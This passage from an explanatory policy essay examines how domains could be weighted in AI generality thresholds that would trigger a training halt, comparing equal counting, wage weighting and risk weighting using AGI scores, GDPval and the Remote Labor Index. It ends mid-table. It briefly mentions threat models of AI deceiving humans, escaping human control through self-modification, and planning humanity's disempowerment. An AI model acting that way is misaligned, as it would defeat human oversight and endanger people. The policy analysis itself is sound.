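# Weighting domains in AI generality thresholds: equal counting, economic value or risk

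## What does a generality threshold weigh, and why do the weights matter?

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop or suspend the training of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones in development, if a stated condition is met. The parties could be companies, a government and the companies under its authority, or several states. The condition could be almost anything they know how to check, such as a serious accident, a quantity of computing power or a test result. A generality threshold is a condition based on the breadth of AI capabilities, such as "halt when AI outperforms humans in most domains" or "at most economically valuable work". A domain is a kind of task, such as software engineering or legal work, in which people and AI systems can be compared.

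Detailed halt proposals tend to rely on computing power instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its members, led by the United States and China, would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A limit on computing power is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch. A regulator can also judge the size of a run from its plan before it begins, whereas a system can be tested only once it exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also prefer computing power because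 tests of dangerous capabilities cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody has foreseen.

But computing power is an input, and both groups concede that its link to danger changes, because the same 10²⁴ operations produce a more capable system each year as algorithms and data improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel revise the limit, using a broad set of capability tests to decide by how much, so capability would still affect the limit indirectly. A limit on computing power also applies whether or not dangerous systems are close. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took roughly four and five times 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft treaty would rule out new runs of that size from its first day.

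A generality threshold would bind only once AI had reached the level that people fear, which makes it easier to sign. The blogger thezvi made this point in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, about the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a ban that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025. The statement's loudest opponents think superintelligence is years away, so in their view the ban should change little until then. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public statement, but a weaker one of a halt that has to begin on a particular day, because someone must then decide whether the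 condition has been met.

### The jagged profile

Deciding whether a system meets a generality threshold is harder because AI improves at different rates in different domains. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, the company has systems that outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, but these systems are "still spikey". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness by adapting tests of human cognition to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of that year. It earned full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. They called this pattern "jagged", a term for systems that are far above humans in some domains and below them in others.

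The weights matter when AI's abilities are uneven across domains. AI then passes domains one at a time, perhaps over many years, where passing a domain means meeting the agreed standard of human performance in it. During that time, whether AI has passed most domains depends on how much each one counts. If its abilities were even, it would pass every domain at about the same time, and any method of counting would give about the same date.

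### Five wordings side by side

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Contracts and forecasts continued to use the phrase for years. In the US Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, defines superintelligence in terms of "most domains or tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, refers instead to "a broad range" of domains. The table compares these with the Statement on Superintelligence and the definition by cognitive abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

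| Source | Exact wording | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Economic value matters; the line is "most" | Whether "most" counts jobs, hours or money |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks" | The line is "most" | The list, the weights, and whether to count domains or tasks |
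| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025, as thezvi reproduces it | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | The line is close to 100% | The list, and how much the few exceptions may weigh |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | A list of ten abilities at 10% each, with AGI at 100% | Any link to economic value |
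| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | equal or surpass "human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Very little about counting | The list, the weights and the line |

The Charter's mention of economic value can be read in two ways. Value may be a filter, in which case the threshold is met when AI does better than humans at more than half of all the kinds of work people pay for. Or it may be a weight, in which case the work AI does better must account for more than half of the money paid. The two readings could give different answers in a country with a few very large occupations and hundreds of small ones.

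The word "or" leaves a similar gap in the Senate bill. Suppose one domain contains 60 tasks and two others contain 20 each. An AI that outperforms humans at every task in the first domain and at none in the others has passed 60% of the tasks but only a third of the domains. Hawley and Blumenthal did not need to settle which count applies, because their bill does not halt anything when AI crosses this line. The bill's duties, chiefly to take part in a federal testing programme, fall on anyone who trains a system with more than 10²⁶ operations. Congress and the Department of Energy would use the definition to know what to watch for. It also requires long-running autonomy and a potential capacity for self-modification that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, would ban whatever meets their definition, with prison terms of up to 20 years, yet they offer less guidance on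 where the line falls.

The Future of Life Institute has used two different thresholds for superintelligence. The preamble to the Statement uses "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans "at most cognitive tasks". Fortune (2025) also used "most" when it covered the launch. The difference hardly matters for a petition, but if the definitions were used as triggers, "most" would be met once AI outperformed all humans at a little over half the tasks, and "essentially all" only when almost none remained.

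Some definitions combine economic value with breadth across domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at human level or better "across a wide range of domains". An AI system that mastered a few very large occupations might meet the first condition but not the second.

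*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested how much such differences matter. It used sources from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but not under one based on human cognitive tests, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The exercise used the same systems throughout, but one person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so it is an illustration more than a measurement.

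### The weighted score

A single formula can express all of these wordings. Take a list of n domains. Give each domain i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 100%, and let pᵢ be 1 if AI has passed that domain and 0 if it has not. Then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

and the halt begins when the score exceeds a line T. In words, the weighted score is the sum of the weights of the domains that AI has passed.

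The parties have to make three separate choices here, apart from the standard for passing a domain. (The standard is a real dispute too, since "all humans" is a much higher bar than "a well-educated adult", but assume that they have settled it.)

Setting a generality threshold starts with choosing which domains to list. The Charter covers all work that has economic value, while the Statement covers only cognitive tasks, so construction and nursing would make up a large part of the Charter's list but be partly or wholly missing from the Statement's. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects eight notions of generality from the machine-learning literature, each of which would suggest a different list. They include variety of tasks, variety of goals and success on tasks that were not in the system's training.

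The remaining choices are the weights and the threshold, T. "Most" puts T at 50%. "Essentially all" suggests something like 95%, though nobody has given a figure, and "a broad range" suggests no number. A negotiator can use one of these choices to undo another, because leaving a domain off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A party that loses the argument over weights can therefore reopen it by arguing about which domains belong on the list.

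The choice of weights alone can decide whether training must halt. In a hypothetical case, an AI system has passed six of the ten domains on a list. If every domain counts equally, it scores 60%. If the other four domains, say nursing, construction, teaching and retail, account for 65% of all the wages on the list, weighting by wages gives the same system a score of 35%. With the threshold T at 50%, equal counting triggers the halt, while wage weighting lets training continue.

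Raising the threshold T does not remove the problem. The score exceeds T exactly when the domains AI has not passed weigh less than 100% minus T. If T is 95% and AI has passed nine domains out of ten, the halt does not begin under equal counting, because the missing domain weighs 10%. But if that domain earns only 3% of wages, the wage-weighted score is 97% and the halt begins. A stricter wording such as "essentially all" therefore moves the dispute to the last few domains, where a small difference in weight can decide whether the halt begins. The weights stop mattering only when AI has passed every domain or none.

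### What the three weightings claim to measure

Equal weighting is meant to measure breadth. Its supporters take "general" to mean that a system can do many different things, and they think an extraordinary result in one should not make up for failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten abilities equally to favour breadth over excellence in a few areas. Equal weighting also means the parties do not have to agree on which domains matter most. But it assumes that the list divides abilities into domains of comparable importance.

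Economic-value weighting usually counts each domain in proportion to its wage bill, which is the number of workers times their average pay. The score is then the share of total payroll that goes to work AI could do at least as well as people. This measure is useful to anyone mainly worried about mass unemployment. It also appeals to people who see pay as rough evidence of what a society needs done, and governments already collect the figures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that definitions of this kind reduce social and scientific questions to economic metrics. The objection is stronger when the threshold is used to trigger a halt, because so few people could design a biological weapon that an AI matching their skills would barely raise the score.

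Risk weighting counts each domain by how much AI superiority in it would add to the chance or scale of a catastrophe. Estimating this requires a threat model, which describes a route from AI capabilities to a particular harm. Several of the proposals above reflect this thinking. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, explained the Statement's "essentially all cognitive tasks" by naming the strategic domains he had in mind, including persuasion, hacking and politics. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to take effect before AI can automate AI research, since a system with that one ability might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Sanders and Casar supplement their breadth test with a second test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow it may otherwise be. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’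 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to deceive humans. These are single triggers without weights, but they rest on the same judgement that some domains matter far more than others. No statistical office publishes figures for how much more they matter, so the parties to a halt would have to estimate them, and they may well disagree about the threat models too.

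## What follows from counting every domain equally?

Equal weighting is the simplest method to apply, because the parties need only agree on a list of domains and count. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it in full in their definition of AGI, and their score shows how much the result still depends on which domains are listed.

### The ten-domain score

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities. Over about a century, researchers gave people large and varied sets of mental tests and treated each group of scores that rose and fell together as one ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the abilities that depend on the body, such as touch and movement, and arranged the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

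| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
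| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Unlike the weighted score defined earlier, these totals include partial credit. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally, but not the smaller abilities within each domain. Of the 10 points for reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 and planning 1. GPT-5 earned its 7 points with full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), half marks for induction and none for adapting to an unstated rule.

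Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total omits physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they do not offer it as a forecast of automation. Their example questions are in English and assume a particular culture. They also refuse to count workarounds. A chatbot can seem to remember last week's conversation if its user pastes the transcript back in, but GPT-5 still gets zero for memory storage. If the parties to a halt decided to allow such aids, that alone could raise the total by as much as ten points.

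OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Hendrycks and colleagues' results website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores that September. Newer systems would almost certainly score higher, but their abilities remain uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. GPT-5's row is therefore a useful example of a jagged profile, but it doesn't show how far AI had come by the end of 2026.

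### Dividing the same results differently

With the line at 50%, a halt tied to this score would have begun with GPT-5. That outcome depends on where Hendrycks and colleagues drew the boundaries between domains. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are separate domains on their list, and GPT-5 did very well in all of them. Suppose they had treated these as a single domain called academic skills. GPT-5's average in it would be 97%, the list would have eight domains, and the score would be

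(97 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 8 ≈ 47%

Training would then have continued. Merging the two long-term memory domains instead raises GPT-5's score to 61%, because its 20% average on them counts once rather than twice. CHC theory gives this merger some support. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that the theory has a single broad ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, although Jolakoski and colleagues describe that grouping as an older one.

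A short formula covers every case. Let S be the score on a list of n domains, and let m be the system's average on k domains that somebody merges into one. The merger changes the score by

(k − 1)(S − m) ÷ (n − k + 1)

Merging domains where AI is stronger than its overall average lowers the score, and merging domains where it is weaker raises it. Splitting a domain has the opposite effect. The table applies equal weights to GPT-5's results under several divisions, all of which use headings from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last column replaces partial credit with a pass mark of 100%.

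| Division of the list | Domains | GPT-5's average | Domains with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics split into its five branches | 14 | 69% | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Two long-term memory domains merged | 9 | 61% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| As published | 10 | 57% | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Every smaller ability counted alike | 47 | 54% | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 8 | 47% | 0 of 8 (0%) |
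| Speed split into its ten tests | 19 | 44% | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The average ranges from 44% to 69% depending on how the domains are grouped, although GPT-5's answers stay the same. The share of domains with full marks varies even more. It falls to zero when the three academic domains are merged, because GPT-5 lost one point on culture, which is enough to fail the whole merged domain. This share is closer than the average to how a treaty would work, since a halt needs a definite standard for passing, but it is also less stable.

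Jolakoski and colleagues met the same problem when modelling how reliance on AI might affect human thinking. They needed to reduce the ten domains to two groups, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill). They left out vision and hearing, which fit neither. With the two groups weighted equally, GPT-5 scored 0.54 of their human baseline. Moving the two memory domains from the crystallised group to the fluid one raised the ratio to 0.66, because knowledge, reading and mathematics then made up half of the result by themselves. Dropping the memory domains instead raised it to 0.72. Where they put vision and hearing made little difference.

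Other researchers have made different lists from similar evidence. At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also divided general intelligence into ten faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition among them, but has no separate entry for mathematics. If a treaty weighted these ten equally, social cognition would count for 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains, and the part they test most directly, theory of mind, carries 2%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases a generality score on CHC theory, but it weights mind and body equally, so four cognitive domains share half of the weight and a single domain for sensing and movement carries the other half. A chatbot with perfect marks in all four cognitive domains would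 score 50%.

### The principle of indifference

Philosophers of probability have long known about this difficulty. Under the principle of indifference, people assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to think one likelier than another. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, illustrated the problem with a book of unknown colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability that it is red is one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, so the three probabilities add up to more than one. Keynes proposed applying the principle only to possibilities that cannot be divided into others of the same kind, such as the faces of a die.

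Equal weights for domains follow the same reasoning, though they express importance instead of probability. If nobody can show that one domain matters more than another, each gets the same weight. Keynes's remedy is of little use here because abilities have no obvious smallest unit. Mathematics divides into algebra and calculus, and algebra into smaller topics. CHC theory gives a reason for drawing the boundaries where it does, since its broad abilities come from patterns in test results. But those patterns show which abilities vary together among people, not that the abilities are equally important or that AI systems have the same structure. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, so merging two domains seldom changes a person's total by much. GPT-5's abilities are far more uneven, so its total changes a lot with the grouping.

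People who try to judge each item on its merits are also affected by the grouping. Psychologists call this partition dependence. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. They gave others a version with several branches missing. The second group should have moved all of the missing probability to the branch for "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it and spread the rest over the causes they could still see. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people to estimate the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Estimates were higher when the wording suggested two possibilities, Sunday or the rest of the week, than when it brought all seven days to mind.

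A 1988 study by Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt is closest to the case of a halt, because it concerned weights. When the researchers split one criterion for a decision into several parts, people gave the parts more total weight than others had given the undivided criterion. So even if negotiators rejected equal weights and discussed each domain separately, they would probably still give extra weight to the areas that were divided most finely in the list.

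### Criticism of the equal weights

Reynolds criticized the equal weights most directly, within days of the paper's release. In his example, a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage earns 9 points, the same as a system with those two results reversed. But a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience, while a slow one can still learn. "Equal weighting isn't neutral", he wrote, because it amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally.

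Reynolds proposed weighting each ability by how much the others depend on it. Ideally, researchers would measure this by damaging one ability and seeing what happens to the rest, but that would be unethical in people and is difficult in AI systems that outsiders cannot open up. He instead based the weights on psychologists' figures for how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, and on his own judgements about which abilities contribute to the others. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning and 13% each for knowledge and mathematics down to 7% for each of the memory domains and 6% for speed.

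Applying these weights to GPT-5's row gives about 64%, which is higher than the original score. Reynolds had objected that a system without memory could look too general, yet he lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%. The score rises because knowledge, mathematics and reading track general intelligence closely in people and are also the areas where AI is strongest. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point for others to revise, so the result does not refute his argument that some abilities matter more. But it does show how hard it is to find weights that express even a clearly stated view of what matters.

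Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. GPT-5 gets 24% on his stricter measure. Aguilera Briones is more favourable to the list of domains. It rests on a theory, which people proposing a definition of AGI cannot rewrite to suit themselves. But they still choose the weights, how to adapt the tests and how to add up the results.

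Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They described their weights as one of many possible configurations and said that others could be reasonable. They also warned that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten scores along with the total. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Hiscott (2025) went further in a companion article, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, and called a system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". That is hard to reconcile with an average, which would let high scores in nine domains make up for a zero in the tenth.

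Publishing the full profile works well for researchers who want to describe a system. Reynolds (2026) gives another reason to do so in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A total can stay the same while half of the underlying results improve and half get worse, and nobody who has only the total can tell. But deciding whether to begin a halt means turning the ten scores into a yes or a no, which again requires choosing weights.

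### Equal weights in a negotiation

Equal weights still have advantages for parties who distrust each other. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and no party can argue for extra points on a domain that suits it, because every domain must have the same weight. The weights also stay fixed when wages or theories of catastrophe change. If the parties fear a system that can do nearly everything, rather than one that excels at a few valuable things, a count of domains comes close to measuring what they fear. Reynolds criticizes equal weights but would still keep the equal-weight score as a baseline and publish it beside any alternative, which would show whether the choice of weights changed the result.

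Equal counting protects less against bargaining than it seems to, because the parties can still bargain over the list of domains. Take the hypothetical system from earlier that has passed six domains out of ten and scores 60%. A party that wants training to continue can propose counting three of the passed domains, say translation, copywriting and editing, as one. The system has then passed four domains out of eight, which is exactly 50%, so the halt does not begin. A party that wants a halt can propose splitting software engineering into design, programming and testing. Both proposals sound like tidying up, and a delegate who would object to tripling the weight of software might accept splitting it into three domains.

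Strict thresholds are sensitive to the length of the list. If the halt requires a score above 95%, a system that fails one domain completely can trigger it only if the list has at least 21 domains. Under the ten-domain score, a 95% threshold therefore amounts to requiring near-perfection in every domain, including memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a research breakthrough. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released system scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he said that newer models had made him more confident of this. On this equal-weighted scale, a threshold of "most" would have taken effect in 2025, while "essentially all" might not do so for several more years.

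It is too late to reduce the scope for manipulation by fixing the list before anyone knows how AI will score on it. Everyone already knows that AI is strong in text and mathematics and weaker in vision, so each delegation can work out which ways of dividing up the domains favour it. The next best option is to borrow a list from a source that predates the dispute, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, though they still had to decide what to leave out and whether to count memory as one domain or two.

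A list also won't stay the same for long if its owner is free to improve it. Artificial Analysis ranks AI models with an index that many developers follow. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, version 4.0 gave equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and a general category. The best models scored 50 on it, compared with 73 on the previous version. Harder tests may explain most of that drop, but a halt triggered by a score of 60 would have begun under the old version and lapsed under the new one. The company has since regrouped its tests, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists knowledge work in place of agents. Such revisions make sense for a ranking, but a treaty would need a rule for converting old scores into new ones, or a ban on revising the list, in which case the tests would slowly become too easy or irrelevant.

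Equal counting also gives trivial and dangerous abilities the same importance. In the ten-domain score, planning a sequence of actions is worth 1 point, and so is moving a mouse pointer quickly, which an examiner can test by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the total to measure danger. They separately define an AI that could engineer a pandemic and one that could attack power grids or financial systems, and they note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

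## How is "most economically valuable work" turned into weights?

Economic-value weighting starts from the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the Charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019. The Charter gives no method for measuring such work, but OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The suggested trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which requires a forecast rather than a score.

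### The clause in the Microsoft contract

The phrase became commercially important through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened.

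In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison takes this test to replace the Charter's definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition, so that a system would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn those returns. The companies had not disclosed the contract, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

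Profit is a poor measure of how much work AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion from one popular product while its systems remained worse than people at most jobs. A developer could also give away a model that outperforms people at nearly everything and earn nothing from it. The $100 billion figure came from what investors were due, not from any level of ability.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft kept the AGI clause but agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. The companies revised the deal again on 27 April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft no longer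 needed to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

OpenAI's leaders have spoken of AGI more loosely in remarks that the newsletter Tech Trenches collected from other outlets. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that he personally thought OpenAI had reached it.

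This history is relevant to a halt triggered by AGI because two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried to make AGI a trigger in their own agreement. They used a profit figure, then a panel, and then dropped the trigger. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion is less fit to be a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict. Which verdict would benefit OpenAI depends on the agreement. Declaring AGI early would have released it from obligations to Microsoft, but under a halt the same declaration would stop its own training runs.

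### From a phrase to a number

Parties that adopted the Charter's phrase would first have to decide what to count. If AI could do 55% of the tasks in every occupation but no whole job by itself, it would score 55% if the parties counted tasks and zero if they counted jobs. Counting hours also gives different weights from counting pay. The United States has roughly 3 million cashiers, who earn about $30,000 a year, and 750,000 lawyers, who earn about $180,000. If both groups work similar hours, cashiers get four times as much weight as lawyers by hours worked. By total wages, lawyers get one and a half times as much weight as cashiers ($135 billion against $90 billion).

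The parties would also have to decide whether to base the weights on wages, spending or profit. Spending includes materials, machinery, rent and the owner's profit as well as wages, so it gives more weight than wages do to industries that need little labour. Real estate, for example, accounts for more than a tenth of American GDP but employs fewer than one worker in fifty. Its share of GDP comes largely from rents, including the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves. Weights based on profit would depend on how much competition each industry faces, which has little to do with how hard the work is.

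An international agreement faces a further problem because wages differ between countries. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all desk work and nothing else. Country A has 100 million workers who earn $60,000 on average, and desk work accounts for 65% of their pay. Country B has 500 million workers who earn $5,000 on average, and desk work accounts for 30%. If the threshold is 50% of total pay, the system has crossed it in A but not in B.

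Even if the two countries are pooled, the choice of exchange rate alone decides whether training must stop. At market exchange rates, A's wage bill is $6 trillion and B's is $2.5 trillion, and the combined score is 55%. But a dollar buys more in a poorer country, and economists often adjust for this. If B's average wage is worth $15,000 at A's prices, B's wage bill becomes $7.5 trillion and the combined score falls to 46%.

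A treaty between the United States and China would face this choice, and each government compiles its own wage statistics. Either could change the score by reclassifying workers, perhaps for ordinary administrative reasons. The parties could instead use one country's wages for both, but the other country would then be bound by weights based on an economy unlike its own.

Unpaid work raises a similar difficulty, because the Charter's phrase is "economically valuable", not "paid", and looking after a child is valuable whether or not anyone pays for it. In 2018 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, estimated that unpaid care work would be worth about 9% of world GDP at minimum wages. If paid wages make up roughly half of GDP and AI could do none of the unpaid care work, including it would reduce a score of 55% to about 47%. The result also depends on the hourly rate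 used. An hour a lawyer spends looking after her child is worth far more if statisticians use the income she gives up than if they use a childminder's wage.

### GDPval: wages choose the occupations

The closest thing to an official test of the Charter's phrase is OpenAI's *GDPval*. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest wage bills. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had an AI model label every task listed for each occupation in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

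This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal document or producing an engineering drawing. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work as good or better.

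GDPval uses wages to select occupations but not to calculate its headline score. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that score on a public set of 220 tasks, five per occupation, and every task counts the same. Concierges, included because real estate is one of the nine sectors, therefore count as much as software developers. In terms of the two readings of the Charter, GDPval uses economic value as a filter and then weights the occupations equally.

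A value-weighted score would be easy to calculate, because the researchers also gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage in that occupation. In the public set these values run from $12.59 to $4,114.20, so the most valuable task would count about 327 times as much as the least valuable. Weighting by value would probably have lowered the 2025 scores, since the models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse as tasks became longer.

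In 2025 the best system on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3%. A halt set to begin when a system's score passed 50% would have taken effect between those two dates.

More recent results no longer include a comparison with people. OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives GDPval scores only from a version run by Artificial Analysis, and Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by their results against each other. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, on a scale that fixes another AI model at 1600. These ratings show which model does better work, but applying a generality threshold requires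 knowing whether AI does better than people.

### The Remote Labor Index: prices that freelancers charged

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) approached economic value more directly in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and obtained others from professionals who had put their work online. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, any files needed for the work and the finished product. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and took a median of 11.5 hours. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

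Each project's value is the price the professional reported for the original work. The median is $200 and the highest prices exceed $10,000. These are actual prices from different years, not adjusted for inflation. The index's headline number, the automation rate, counts every project equally, whatever its price. A second measure, dollars earned, adds up the prices of the projects a system completed successfully. The table compares the two measures for the four systems that earned the most in 2025, out of a possible $143,991.

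| AI system | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |

Weighting by price cuts every score by more than half, because the systems succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. It also changes the ranking, because Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less. These results are based on only four to six successes per system, so one expensive project could have changed them.

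Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects when the client always uses the cheapest acceptable method. Unlike the automation rate, it includes the cost of running the AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best automation rate had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. On GDPval, GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9% of comparisons, so it would easily pass a 50% threshold there but fall far short of one on the automation rate. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, and both count how often AI does at least as well as a professional. But GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and often end in a document, while many of the freelance projects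 behind the automation rate require 3D models, video or working software.

### How much each occupation weighs

Neither headline score weights occupations by their wage bills, though the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figures needed to do so. The table uses the Bureau's May 2024 survey, as did Patwardhan and colleagues. The figures are approximate, but the differences are much too large for rounding to matter.

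| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Share of US wages |
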